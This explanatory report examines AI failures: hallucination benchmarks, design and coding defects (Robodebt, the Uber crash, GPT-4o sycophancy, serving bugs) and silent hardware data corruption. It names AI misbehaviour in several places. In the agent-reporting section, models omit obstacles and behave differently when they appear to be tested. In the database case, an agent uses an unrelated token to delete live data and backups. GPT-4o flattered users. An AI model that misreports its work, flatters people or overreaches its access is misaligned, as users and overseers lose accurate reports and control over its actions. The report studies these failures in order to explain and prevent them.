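Kalai and colleagues reply that a model which never hallucinates is easy to build. It could use a calculator and a database of questions and answers, and say "I don't know" to everything else. The two positions are compatible because Xu and colleagues count any output that differs from the correct answer as a hallucination, including "I don't know". Their proof therefore shows that no model can answer every question correctly, not that a model must assert something false. Because they constructed the world in the proof to make the models fail, the proof also gives no estimate of how often a model will be wrong about medicine or law.

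But a database that refuses most questions is of little use, and people want chatbots to answer questions that nobody has written down in advance. Other theoretical work, which Kalai and colleagues cite, proves that for broad classes of languages, a model that generalises beyond its training data must either produce some invalid text or fail to produce the full range of valid text. Abstention also works only if the model's confidence is a good guide to whether it is right. Developers therefore have to decide how many correct answers they will give up to avoid a false one.

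### How often models guess instead of declining

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, built a benchmark to measure this choice. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, put 6,000 questions on 42 topics, from law and health to software, to 36 models. The models could not search the web, and the instructions told them that declining was better than giving a wrong answer. A grading model then sorted the answers into correct ($c$), partially correct ($p$), incorrect ($i$) and not attempted ($a$). The benchmark defines its hallucination rate as

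$$\frac{i}{p+i+a}$$

The rate covers only the questions that the model did not answer correctly. A rate of 80% means that the model gave false answers to 80% of those questions, not 80% of all questions, and declined or partly answered the rest. The share of all questions that it answered falsely is the rate multiplied by the share it did not answer correctly.

The main score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones. A wrong answer loses one point, as in the scoring rule above with $t=0.5$. In November 2025, only three models scored above zero, which is what a model would score by refusing every question. Claude 4.1 Opus had the highest score, 4.8.

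Much has changed in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (October 2026). Claude Fable 5.2, at its maximum setting, now leads with an accuracy of 79% and a score of 67. The last column and the two approximate rates in the table below are calculated from the published figures.

| Model | Version of the test | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | False answers per 100 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
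| GPT-5 (high) | November 2025 | 39% | 81% | 49 |
| Grok 4 | November 2025 | 39% | 64% | 39 |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | November 2025 | 36% | about 49% | 31 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | November 2025 | 16% | 26% | 22 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (max) | v1.1 | 79% | about 57% | 12 |

Claude Fable 5.2 gives far fewer false answers than Claude 4.1 Opus did, but its hallucination rate is no lower. The rate covers only the questions a model doesn't answer correctly. Claude Fable 5.2 has few of these, but it still guesses at about half or more of them. Claude 4.5 Haiku, by contrast, had the lowest rate of the four older models in the table but gave more false answers than correct ones.

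The two versions of the test are not directly comparable, because the new one leaves out questions that had become too easy. Removing those questions lowered most models' scores, so an easier test does not explain the rise in accuracy.

Google's Gemini 4 Carbon now has the lowest hallucination rate, at about 4%, and Gemini 4 Argon's is almost the same. Whatever its accuracy, Gemini 4 Carbon gave false answers to at most about 4 of every 100 questions. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has the third-lowest rate, at 8%. A low rate therefore does not show that a model knows a lot, since a model can achieve one by declining to answer nearly every question it would get wrong.

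Which model is preferable depends on how serious an error would be. If Claude Fable 5.2 gave the same answers under the stricter rule with $t=0.75$, its 12 false answers would lose it 36 points and its score would fall from 67 to about 43. The models tested also had explicit permission to decline. Ordinary users rarely give that permission, and a chatbot may guess more often without it.

### What happens in a conversation with sources

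Many people ask language models for explanations and then ask follow-up questions, which makes hallucinations harder to measure than in short questions with one right answer. HalluHard tests such conversations with 950 opening questions about legal cases, research papers, medical guidelines and programming. A second language model plays the user and asks two follow-ups, and the tested model has to cite a source for its claims. An automated judge then looks up and reads the sources to check whether each one exists and supports the claim. Outside programming, the hallucination rate is the share of checked claims that fail either check. In programming, it is the share of answers that contain an invented package, function or installation command.

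| Model | Legal cases | Research | Medical guidelines | Programming | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, no reasoning | 46% | 79% | 73% | 37% | 59% |
| GPT-5.2, reasoning | 34% | 75% | 74% | 32% | 54% |
| GPT-5.2, reasoning and web search | 36% | 53% | 49% | 16% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, no web search | 45% | 84% | 86% | 26% | 60% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, web search | 33% | 30% | 29% | 29% | 30% |

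These figures are high partly because Fan and colleagues chose difficult questions and required detailed answers with citations. On LongFact, an older test about well-documented topics, the GPT-5 family's rate fell to about 1%. The models in the table are also about a year old, and within each family the more capable ones hallucinated less, so current models may do better.

The judge is another source of uncertainty. In a sample of about 120 claims on research questions, its verdicts on whether a source supported a claim matched those of human checkers 88% of the time, while the two humans agreed 92.5% of the time. That is good enough to distinguish a model that scores 60% from one that scores 30%, but not to rank models a few points apart.

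In the tasks that required citations, the rates rose as the conversation went on. The model receives its own earlier answers along with each new question, and it can build on a mistake in them. Between 3% and 20% of the wrong references in a first answer came up again later. In programming, the rate fell, probably because users tend to start with a broad request and move to narrower ones, such as fixing a single function. The test covered only three turns, so it does not show what happens in longer conversations.

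### What search, reasoning and abstention can fix

Web search is a form of retrieval, in which a system looks up documents and adds them to the model's input. It nearly solves the problem for simple questions. GPT-5 with reasoning and web search answered 95.1% of SimpleQA questions correctly, and about 3% of the answers in the test's answer key may be wrong.

In longer answers, search is much better at preventing invented sources than at preventing false descriptions of real ones. On HalluHard's research questions, search reduced the share of claims with a faulty reference from 28% to 6% for GPT-5.2 and from 39% to 7% for Claude Opus 4.5. The share of claims that the cited source did not support fell from 74% to 52% for GPT-5.2 and from 84% to 30% for Claude. The models could not open PDF files from the links they found, and many research papers are available mainly as PDFs, so the models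 may have had a title and a summary but not the details they wrote about. Claude relied more on encyclopedic sources, which probably explains some of its advantage.

Search did not help everywhere, and it slightly raised GPT-5.2's error rate on legal cases and Claude's in programming. Kalai and colleagues point out that search also leaves the incentive to guess in place, because a test that gives no credit for "I don't know" still rewards a guess when the search finds nothing.

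Reasoning before answering helps when the model has the information but must work something out from it, as in counting letters. Its effect on factual claims is less consistent. On legal cases, GPT-5.2's hallucination rate was 46% without reasoning, 29% with a little, 34% with a medium amount and 26% with the most. Claude Opus 4.5 stayed at about 45% at every setting, and DeepSeek's reasoning model did no better than its ordinary one. Fan and colleagues note that models that reason more tend to write longer, more detailed answers, which gives them more chances to be wrong.

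*HalluWorld* (2026) found similarly small gains in a different kind of test, which compares a model's statements with a reference world. On its hardest tasks, reasoning lowered the average hallucination rate of Claude Opus 4.6 from 19.5% to 17.8%, and that of Claude Sonnet 4.6 from 20.0% to 17.9%. OpenAI's 2025 model o3 had the lowest rate, 15.5%, compared with 17.1% for the much newer GPT-5.5. Rates varied widely between tasks. GPT-5.5 made no errors on some and hallucinated more than a third of the time on others.

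Training a model to decline to answer is the most direct remedy, but it has to decline at the right moments. Fan and colleagues asked models 350 short questions, some about artworks and papers they had made up and others about real but obscure ones. Models were more likely to guess rather than decline when the item was real. This may be because the training data contains a little information about an obscure paper, enough for a plausible guess but not for a correct one. A developer who tested a model only with made-up names would therefore overestimate how reliably it declines when it should.

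Reasoning can make a model more or less likely to decline to answer. GPT-5.2 declined more often with reasoning than without it, while the DeepSeek models tended to decline less often. Models also declined far more often on short questions than in long answers. Someone who asks for a two-page summary does not want a refusal, so the model would have to leave out only the details it is unsure of. AA-Omniscience does not test that skill, so a low hallucination rate on the benchmark is weak evidence that a model has it.

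### What an agent leaves out of its report

Suppose a manager asks an agent to add up the year's sales from twelve monthly files, and one file is missing. The agent adds up the other eleven and reports the total without mentioning the gap. Every figure it used may be correct, but the manager now believes a false total.

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, published in November 2026, reports more omissions of this type. In two tests, the new models failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file, more often than the earlier GPT-6 Astra did. They did about as well as that model on most other tests of whether they behave as intended, and they took fewer improper actions in simulated office tasks. OpenAI added instructions to Codex, its coding agent, that substantially reduce the omissions, which suggests that the models can report obstacles but don't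 do so reliably by default.

Such an omission is a functional failure if the model has merely learned to write tidy summaries, but a control problem if it is trying to mislead the user. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) uses the heading "Blocker Deception", which does not establish which explanation is correct.

Tests may also give too favourable a picture. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, notes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than its predecessor of recognising when it was being tested. A model that reports carefully when it recognises a test may be less careful in ordinary work. Checking the sentences in a report will not reveal an omission, because each of them can be true. A user can find one only by comparing the report with the files themselves, or with a log that the agent did not write.

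## How do faulty design and faulty code cause harm?

A design defect is a fault in the plan for a system, so it is present even when programmers build exactly what the plan describes. A coding error, or bug, is a departure from the plan. Suppose that pharmacy software should warn of any dose above 40 milligrams. If the specification (the document that states what the software must do) gives the limit as 40 and a programmer types 400, a colleague can find the mistake by comparing the program with the document. If the specification itself gives the limit as 400, patients are in the same danger, but the program will match the document and pass tests based on it, so finding the fault takes someone who knows the drug.

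Different people are therefore likely to notice coding errors and design defects. Programmers and testers can often find a coding error before release. A design defect may be more obvious to a welfare lawyer or a test driver, who knows the conditions in which the software will be used but may never see the design.

### Robodebt's averages

Australia's Robodebt scheme relied on a calculation that had a faulty design. The Department of Human Services began the scheme in 2015 to recover supposed welfare overpayments dating back to 2010–11, according to a record of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, the public inquiry that reported in 2023. The scheme averaged a person's income over the financial year and compared the average with the income the person had reported while on benefits, according to ANU Reporter. It treated the difference as hidden income.

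For example, a person might earn A$2,000 in each of 13 fortnights and receive benefits, with no earnings, in the other 13. Averaging the year's income of A$26,000 over 26 fortnights gives A$1,000 per fortnight. The person correctly reported earning nothing while on benefits, but the calculation assigns A$1,000 of income to each of those fortnights, A$13,000 in all.

The size of the false debt depends on the benefit rules. Under a simplified rule, a benefit of A$550 a fortnight might fall by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100. An income of A$1,000 would then reduce the benefit by A$450, so the person would appear to owe $13 \times 450$, or A$5,850, when they actually owe nothing.

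Better programming could not have fixed this calculation, because an annual total does not show how earnings were spread across the year. Someone who earned A$1,000 every fortnight and hid it would have the same total and a real debt. Averaging gives the right answer when earnings are steady, but Peter Whiteford of the Australian National University points out in Austaxpolicy that many people on benefits don't work regular full-time hours. Students are especially likely to have uneven earnings within a tax year, because the tax year does not match the academic year. The design defect was to treat a large difference as proof of a debt rather than as a reason to ask for payslips.

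Australia's Robodebt scheme raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, Mortgage Business reports. According to The New Daily (2023), the government wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people and settled with victims for A$1.2 billion in 2020. The Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* gives a higher number of victims, more than 500,000. The inquiry also heard from mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices.

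Anyone who worked through an example like the one above could have seen the fault before the scheme started. Whiteford warned about it in 2017 and remembers thinking "they can't possibly have done that". Tribunal members saw it too, and Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes that they struck down the use of averaging in numerous individual cases while the scheme continued. The inquiry heard that officials had ignored advice about whether the scheme was legal. The scheme ended only after the Federal Court found it unlawful in late 2019, so for most of the time it ran, the problem was that those in charge did not act on what others had found.

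### The Uber test car in Arizona

On the night of 18 March 2018, an automated Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator sat in the driver's seat to take over if necessary. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last seconds from the car's data. The driving system detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact and recorded no sensor or system failure, but it never classified her as a pedestrian.

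| Seconds before impact | What the system classified her as | Where it expected her to go |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | No prediction; not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Nowhere |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Nowhere |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object by turns | Along the next lane or nowhere |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Nowhere |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
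| 1.5 | Unknown object | Nowhere, but partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

Recognising a person behind a bicycle at night is hard, and failing to do so is a functional insufficiency. Two design decisions made the failure much more dangerous. First, the software discarded an object's earlier positions whenever its classification changed. Direction of travel can't be calculated from a single position, so after most changes the software predicted that the woman would stay where she was. If an object in a traffic lane then kept the label of vehicle or bicycle for a moment, the software assumed that it would follow the lane. Second, Uber's engineers had made no provision for people crossing outside a crosswalk. The software could predict such a crossing only from a pedestrian's observed movement, and only if it kept classifying the person as a pedestrian.

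A third decision was to delay emergency braking. Uber worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently for no reason, so the software held back the brakes for one second after detecting an emergency. During that second, the software was supposed to check the hazard or the operator was supposed to take over, but the operator got no alert. If hard braking could no longer prevent the crash after the delay, the software sounded an alarm and began to slow the car gently, instead of braking hard to soften the impact.

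The recorded figures allow a rough estimate of how much the delay mattered. When the software recognised the emergency, 1.2 seconds before impact, the car was moving at 43 mph (19.3 metres per second) and was about 22 metres from the woman. Uber allowed a maximum deceleration of 7 metres per second squared, which gives a stopping distance of

$$\frac{v^2}{2a}=\frac{19.3^2}{2\times 7}\approx 27\text{ metres}$$

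Full braking at that moment would therefore not have stopped the car in time, but would have cut the speed at impact from 39 mph to about 17. However, Uber also limited how quickly the braking could build up, and with that limit, braking without the delay would have reduced the speed only to about 35 mph. The best chance of stopping in time was in the four seconds before the emergency, while the software kept discarding its record of the woman's movements.

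The Volvo that Uber had modified came with an emergency braking system that could detect pedestrians. Uber switched it off during automated driving because its radar used the same frequencies as Uber's, and the brakes had no way to prioritise one system's commands over the other's. Volvo simulated 20 versions of the woman's movements and found that its system would have avoided the collision in 17. In the other three, the car would have hit her at less than 10 mph. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, so these results may be optimistic, but in a British test centre's track test with a dummy and a bicycle, the standard car also either stopped in time or slowed down a lot.

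Uber could have seen the fault well before the crash. It trained its operators with motorised dummies that crossed the road like jaywalkers, and operators told investigators that they routinely encountered real jaywalkers. The company's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times. But Uber's automated driving division had no safety manager whose only job was to assess the risks of testing on public roads, so nobody changed the software in response to what the trainers and operators knew.

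The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause of the crash. She was streaming a video on her phone and spent about a third of the driving time looking down. The investigators concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to react. They listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of operators as contributing causes. The design made her attention essential because the software left emergencies to her. Some months earlier, Uber had also reduced the crew from two people to one.

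After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's history when its classification changes, to allow for pedestrians crossing anywhere, and to brake without delay. It also arranged for Volvo's system to stay on. In Uber's own simulation, a later version of the software recognised the woman 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time.

### An update that rewarded flattery

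In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it made the model sycophantic, or too agreeable. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that the model flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI saw possible risks to mental health but did not report particular injuries.

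The fault was in post-training, which rewards answers that score highly on a combination of signals, such as whether they are correct, helpful and safe. For this update, OpenAI added the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that users give in ChatGPT as another signal. A thumbs-down often means that something went wrong, but people also tend to approve of answers that agree with them.

A small example shows how an extra signal can reverse the result. Suppose a user asks about a weak business plan. A frank answer scores 0.8 on the existing signals and 0.6 on approval, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If approval has weight $w$ and the existing signals have weight $1-w$, the totals are

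$$\text{frank}=0.8-0.2w \qquad\qquad \text{flattering}=0.6+0.3w$$

The frank answer has the higher total when $w$ is below 0.4. Raising $w$ above 0.4 gives the flattering answer the higher total, so training will favour it in every such case, even if nobody asked for flattery.

OpenAI's explanation is similar but more cautious. Its early assessment was that several changes, including the new signal, had each looked beneficial alone but together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. The update also changed how the model used its memory of earlier chats, and OpenAI had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases. Its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. Neither account establishes how much the thumbs ratings contributed.

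The tests before release had a related weakness. OpenAI tried the update on a small number of users and got good results, but its measures included the same thumbs ratings. A trial that counts approval can't reveal that training has given approval too much weight. OpenAI's other tests of behaviour also looked good. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but none of the behaviour tests required for release measured it. The safety tests dealt mainly with malicious users.

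Before the launch, some of OpenAI's expert testers reported that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, though they did not name sycophancy as the problem. OpenAI chose to rely on the favourable figures over the testers' impressions and released the update, which it later called the wrong decision. It completed the release on Friday 25 April. By Sunday the problem was clear, and on Monday OpenAI began restoring the earlier version, which took about a day. It has since added tests for sycophancy and said that it would let concerns about behaviour block a release even when the figures look good.

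### The agent that deleted a database

In April 2026 the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company whose software car rental firms use for bookings and payments. The agent was working on a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, a separate area for testing changes. Crane's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* gives the founder's account of what happened next.

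The agent ran into a problem with login details and tried to solve it by deleting a volume, a unit of storage. Doing so required a token, a key that lets a program send commands to Railway, the company that hosted the data. The agent found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created that token to manage web addresses, but it could also be used to delete storage. The agent's single command deleted the live data and its backups within nine seconds.

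The next morning, the rental firms had no record of the customers who arrived to collect cars. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup and helped the firms rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Railway later recovered the data, Abdelwahab reports for the company in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*.

Railway's interface for programs, its API, worked as designed. It checked the token and carried out the command, as it would have done for any other program. The defect was that so little stood between one mistaken command and the loss of a company's data:

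| Missing safeguard | What was in place | What it would have changed |
|---|---|---|
| A token limited to its purpose | A token with access to everything in the account | The deletion would have failed |
| Confirmation by a person | None for commands sent through the API | Someone could have noticed that the volume held live data |
| A delay before permanent deletion | 48 hours on Railway's website, none through the API | PocketOS could have cancelled the deletion |
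| Backups that survive a deletion | Backups that disappeared from view along with the volume | PocketOS could have restored recent data at once |

The two companies disagree about some of this. Crane wrote that Railway offered no way to limit a token. Abdelwahab replied that narrower tokens existed, but admitted that the option was not obvious when creating a token and that the easiest route gave too much access. Crane believed that the backups were lost because Railway kept them on the same volume. Abdelwahab said that the command had made them look unavailable and that Railway also keeps separate copies for disasters. PocketOS was partly responsible too, because it had left a powerful token in a file that the agent could read and had no recent backup elsewhere.

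The agent had written instructions not to take destructive steps unless the user asked for them. But a language model only uses the instructions in a prompt as part of the text from which it predicts its next action. They do not block a command as a missing permission would. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment. That may be right, but it is weak evidence of why the agent acted, because a model produces explanations of its actions in the same way as any other text.

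An experiment with older models found a similar gap between words and actions. In *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents*, Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026) gave seven models access to files and a programming tool. Asked to delete a patient's record "just for fun", one agent wrote that this would be unethical and illegal, then read the file repeatedly and tried to run code that would remove the record. In a harmless task, an agent correctly calculated an average profit, then repeated the calculation until it reached the ten-turn limit. The experiment included only four tasks, so it can't show how common such behaviour is, but it supports Yu and colleagues' proposal that a separate program check each action before it takes effect.

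Railway's staff knew about the missing delay at least eleven days before PocketOS lost its data. On 13 April another customer reported in *Postgress volume lost* (antjanlaban, 2026) that they had deleted the wrong volume through the API, and asked for help. A Railway employee replied that the 48-hour recovery period applied only to deletions made through the website, not the API. The customer described the deletion as their own mistake, so the defect was dangerous even without an AI agent. An agent adds to the danger because it can find a token and use it within seconds, before anyone notices. Railway has since extended the 48-hour period to deletions through the API, as announced in *Undoable volume deletes* (Railway, 2026).

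### The Arkansas care formula

The Arkansas software that Hoffmann describes assigned the wrong hours of home care because a coding error kept it from working as its designers intended. One person who lost care was Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy and joined the state's programme after moving there in 2008. Her case is in the AI Incident Database.

A single coding mistake can cause errors like these. Suppose the specification places anyone with a certain diagnosis in a group that needs more care, but the program checks the wrong field of the form for that diagnosis. The program then assigns too few hours of care to everyone with the diagnosis, but the right number to everyone else.

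The vendor could have found the fault before the state used the software. A tester could have invented one patient for each condition on the form, calculated the hours by hand from the specification and compared them with the program's output. Invented patients would have let the tester check even rare conditions. After the launch, the people whose hours fell knew that something was wrong, but they could not see the calculation.

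Correct code would not have removed every problem. According to another record in the AI Incident Database, small changes in the answers could lead to very different amounts of care. A coding error can cause such jumps, but so can a design that sorts people into bands. If one band gets 20 hours a week and the next gets 35, a single answer near the boundary can change a person's care by 15 hours a week, even if the program follows its specification exactly.

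The algorithm's designer, Brant Fries, defends the method in IHPI's *What happens when an algorithm cuts your health care*, a copy of a 2018 article from The Verge. Fries says that studies support this way of dividing care and that the total amount of care available is a separate question. Fries also criticises Arkansas for moving to the new system without explaining it properly, and suggests letting people adjust the results. An assessor allowed to do this could have restored some of the lost hours before anyone had found the bug.

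### Three bugs at Anthropic

Bugs in the software that runs a language model can be much harder to reproduce than the one in Arkansas. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three that intermittently made Claude's answers worse for some users in August and September 2025. All three were in the software and settings that send requests to servers and turn the model's calculations into text, rather than in the chips.

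The first bug sent some short requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers that Anthropic had set up for very long ones, where the answers were worse. It began on 5 August and at first affected 0.8% of the model's requests. On 29 August a routine change in how Anthropic spread requests across its servers increased the share, which reached 16% in the worst hour on 31 August. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message sent to the wrong type of server. The routing tended to keep a user on the same server, so some people got bad answers repeatedly while others noticed nothing.

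The second bug was a wrong setting on servers that use Google's TPU chips. From 25 August it occasionally gave a high probability to words or characters that should almost never appear. A user who asked a question in English might see a Thai greeting in the middle of the answer, and programmers got code with obvious mistakes. Anthropic reversed the change on 2 September.

The third bug was in the compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for the chip. To choose the next word, the system first finds the most probable candidates, and Anthropic used a fast approximate method for this search. The method was supposed to risk mistakes only among the least likely words, but the bug sometimes made it drop the most likely one. If the model gives three words probabilities of 70%, 20% and 10% and the search drops the first, the system picks the second word two-thirds of the time and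 the third word one-third of the time. The model then continues the answer from a word that should have been unlikely.

An earlier workaround had hidden this bug. In December 2024 Anthropic's engineers found that the most probable word sometimes disappeared, and they traced this to rounding. One part of the calculation used 16-bit numbers and another used more precise 32-bit numbers, so the two could rank different words highest. The engineers added a workaround, then in August 2025 corrected the mismatch and removed the workaround, thinking it was no longer needed. Without it, the fault in the approximate search began to affect answers. That fault appeared only with certain model configurations and numbers of requests processed together, and its behavior could change when engineers turned on debugging tools.

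Anthropic's tests missed all three bugs partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so a wrong word in the middle of an answer may not change the final result. The test scores were also noisy. Suppose a model normally answers 80% of 1,000 test questions correctly. Chance alone moves the score by about 1.3 percentage points. If 0.8% of requests go to the wrong server and each of those is 20 points less likely to get a correct answer, the average score falls by only 0.16 points. If 16% of requests go to the wrong server, it falls by 3.2 points, which a test might detect, but only if it runs on the affected servers at the right time. Anthropic said it would start running such tests continuously on the systems that serve users.

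Some users complained in early August, but Anthropic could not distinguish their reports from the usual mix of feedback and did not open an investigation until late that month. Privacy rules limited which conversations its engineers could read. The three bugs also caused different symptoms on different systems, so the complaints did not point to one cause. When complaints surged on 29 August, the engineers did not immediately connect them with that day's change in load. Anthropic closed the incident on 17 September, six weeks after the first bug began, according to its status log, *Model output quality* (2025).

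### When nobody writes the full specification

Even in ordinary code, people can disagree about what counts as a bug. Anthropic's engineers first blamed the rounding mismatch of December 2024 on the compiler. They later found that the compiler was behaving as expected, because a default setting lets it use extra precision. The fault was in Anthropic's own code, which did not account for this.

The difficulty is greater when a system learns its behaviour. OpenAI's training program rewarded the signals that the company had chosen, so the flattery came from a design defect. But OpenAI also publishes a Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave and discourages sycophancy. The updated model departed from that specification, even though the code may have contained no mistakes. A programmer could not settle the matter by comparing the code with the Model Spec line by line, because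 the Model Spec is written in ordinary language and does not define exactly how much praise is too much.

The written rule that PocketOS's agent cited after the deletion raises a similar problem. It forbade destructive "git" commands, which act on a store of program code, unless the user asked for them. Deleting a storage volume is not a git command, so the agent did not break the rule as literally worded, but it did by any sensible reading. In a conventional program, someone would have had to decide in advance which commands to block. Yu and colleagues point out that an agent has no fixed sequence of steps to inspect, because the model produces each step as it goes.

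Researchers also must use judgement to sort real cases. Raji and colleagues distinguish between design failures, implementation failures and missing safety features. They count Idaho's benefits formula as an implementation failure because its builders used such poor data, though the choice of data could equally be part of the design. They place the Uber crash under missing safety features and write that the lack of safeguards was considered a more serious hazard than the failure to recognise the pedestrian.

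When repairing a system, it is more useful to ask which decision has to change and who can change it than whether the fault lies in design or code. Uber could not make its software recognise every pedestrian, but it could keep an object's history and leave Volvo's automatic braking switched on. Railway could not correct the model inside Cursor, but it could delay deletions. The distinction between design and code is still important in liability disputes, where it can matter whether a product departed from its maker's own plan.

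## What happens when the hardware computes wrongly?

A chip can give a wrong result even when the program it runs is correct. If no alarm or error message follows, the error is called silent data corruption, and the AI system uses the wrong number as if it were right. In experiments with language models, most of these errors did little lasting harm but a few ruined the model, and engineers could not reliably tell the two apart from the measurements they normally watch.

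### Why a chip goes wrong

Chips store and process numbers as bits, each either 0 or 1. A particle of cosmic radiation can flip a bit, and so can a manufacturing flaw too slight for the factory's tests to catch. Chips also age, as heat and current gradually change a circuit until its signals arrive too late.

A fault caused by radiation is usually transient. The chip is undamaged, and the same calculation comes out right the next time. A permanent fault, such as a wire stuck at 1, stays in the chip. But many permanent faults show up only intermittently, because they cause errors only at certain temperatures or voltages, or with certain inputs (Tyagi, Hukerikar and colleagues, 2026, *LLM-PRISM*).

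Lasting defects appear to be the main problem in data centres. *SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied 23 defective GPUs (graphics processing units, the chips on which developers train most large models) at ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok. Tests before deployment found only a quarter of the defects. Another quarter surfaced within two months, a further 10% within six months and 40% after about a year, which suggests that wear caused many of them.

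These defects can cause errors only in certain operations or at certain times. *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* (Lei, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a GPU that miscalculated only when one of its many execution units carried out a matrix multiplication. The researchers also restarted a GPU with a known memory fault. It then passed every test, but a month later it was corrupting data again.

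### Crashes and silent errors

A hardware fault that crashes a program delays work, but people know about it. Meta trained its model Llama 3 on 16,384 GPUs. *Addressing Hardware Failures and Silent Data Corruption in the AI Infrastructure Buildout* (Krishnamoorthy and Zorian, 2025) reports that 54 days of that training had 466 interruptions, 419 of them unexpected, and that hardware problems caused 78% of the unexpected ones. Hardware therefore caused about one unexpected interruption every four hours. Zheng and colleagues and *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025) both report a hardware failure every 2.78 hours, but that interval matches all 466 interruptions.

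Silent errors are rarer and, as Meta (2025) notes, can go unnoticed for long periods. Google and Meta drew attention to them in 2021, when each published a paper about processors in its data centres that miscalculated without raising an alarm. In *Resilient AI*, Rabinovitsj gives the example of a calculation of $1.1^{53}$ that returned 0 instead of about 156. Meta later attributed six of the Llama 3 interruptions to silent errors. Google estimated that one occurred every week or two while it trained its Gemini models.

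Meta's count includes only corruption that interrupted the training. Lei and colleagues also looked for corruption that didn't, by running a detector on ByteDance's training jobs for 35 million GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one GPU working for an hour). It found 18 incidents on 13 GPUs, and only three of the incidents had caused a visible failure. At that rate, about one incident per 1.9 million GPU-hours, a single GPU would run for more than 200 years between incidents on average, but a group of 10,000 would have one about every eight days. Incidents fell from 13 in the first half of the period to five in the second as ByteDance removed the faulty chips.

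Even a visible failure can mislead engineers. In one of Zheng and colleagues' cases, a GPU miscounted some data, and the program later crashed in code that was correct. Engineers usually suspect a software bug first and may spend weeks looking for one. In another case, a team repeated the same training run ten times from the same starting point. Six of the runs had sudden jumps in the loss, the average training penalty. The jumps came at different steps, whereas a software bug would normally have caused them at the same step.

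The problem also returns with new equipment. When Meta began training on AMD's MI350X GPUs, silent corruption was one of several new causes of failure, according to *Architecting for Hardware Diversity* (2026). Meta has since cut the training failure rate on those GPUs to less than half its peak.

### What one flipped bit does

Developers often train models with numbers in bfloat16, a 16-bit format. One bit gives the sign $s$, eight give the exponent $e$ and seven give the fraction $m$. The value of an ordinary number is

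$$(-1)^s\times 2^{\,e-127}\times\left(1+\frac{m}{128}\right)$$

For 0.5, $s=0$, $e=126$ and $m=0$. Flipping a single bit can have very different effects:

| Bit that flips | Sign, exponent and fraction | Value |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 01111110 0000000 | 0.5 |
| Top exponent bit | 0 11111110 0000000 | about $1.7\times10^{38}$ |
| Second exponent bit | 0 00111110 0000000 | about $2.7\times10^{-20}$ |
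| Lowest fraction bit | 0 01111110 0000001 | about 0.504 |

The error in the top exponent bit is easy to catch. The largest number in bfloat16 is about $3.4\times10^{38}$, so just doubling the wrong value gives infinity. Further calculations can then produce "not a number" (NaN), the result of an undefined operation such as infinity minus infinity. A program can check for both with little extra computation. Lockwood's *Silent data corruption* describes how engineers can then go back to a saved copy of the model and repeat the calculation. The flip in the second exponent bit makes the number almost zero, which seldom matters if it was one of thousands in a sum.

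An error in the lowest fraction bit of a bfloat16 number changes its value by less than 1%. The format has no value between 0.5 and about 0.504, so ordinary rounding already produces errors up to half as large, and one more small error makes little difference. Rounding errors tend to cancel out because rounding goes up about as often as down. But if a faulty wire holds the lowest bit at 1, the errors can only increase a number's magnitude, and they may add up over many calculations.

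In *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026) flipped each bit position in turn while training a small language model. Only flips in the exponent had a measurable effect, but each run lasted only 1,000 steps, which may be too short for small errors to accumulate. Real faults can also flip more than one bit. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026), a large simulation of faults in GPU circuits, found that single-bit flips made up a minority of the bit flips those faults caused.

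### What faulty chips do to a model in training

In each training step, the model first processes some examples, which is called the forward pass. In the backward pass, the program computes the gradient, which lists how the loss would change with each parameter, and then uses it to update the parameters. When many GPUs train one model together, they average their gradients, so an error on one GPU can reach all of them.

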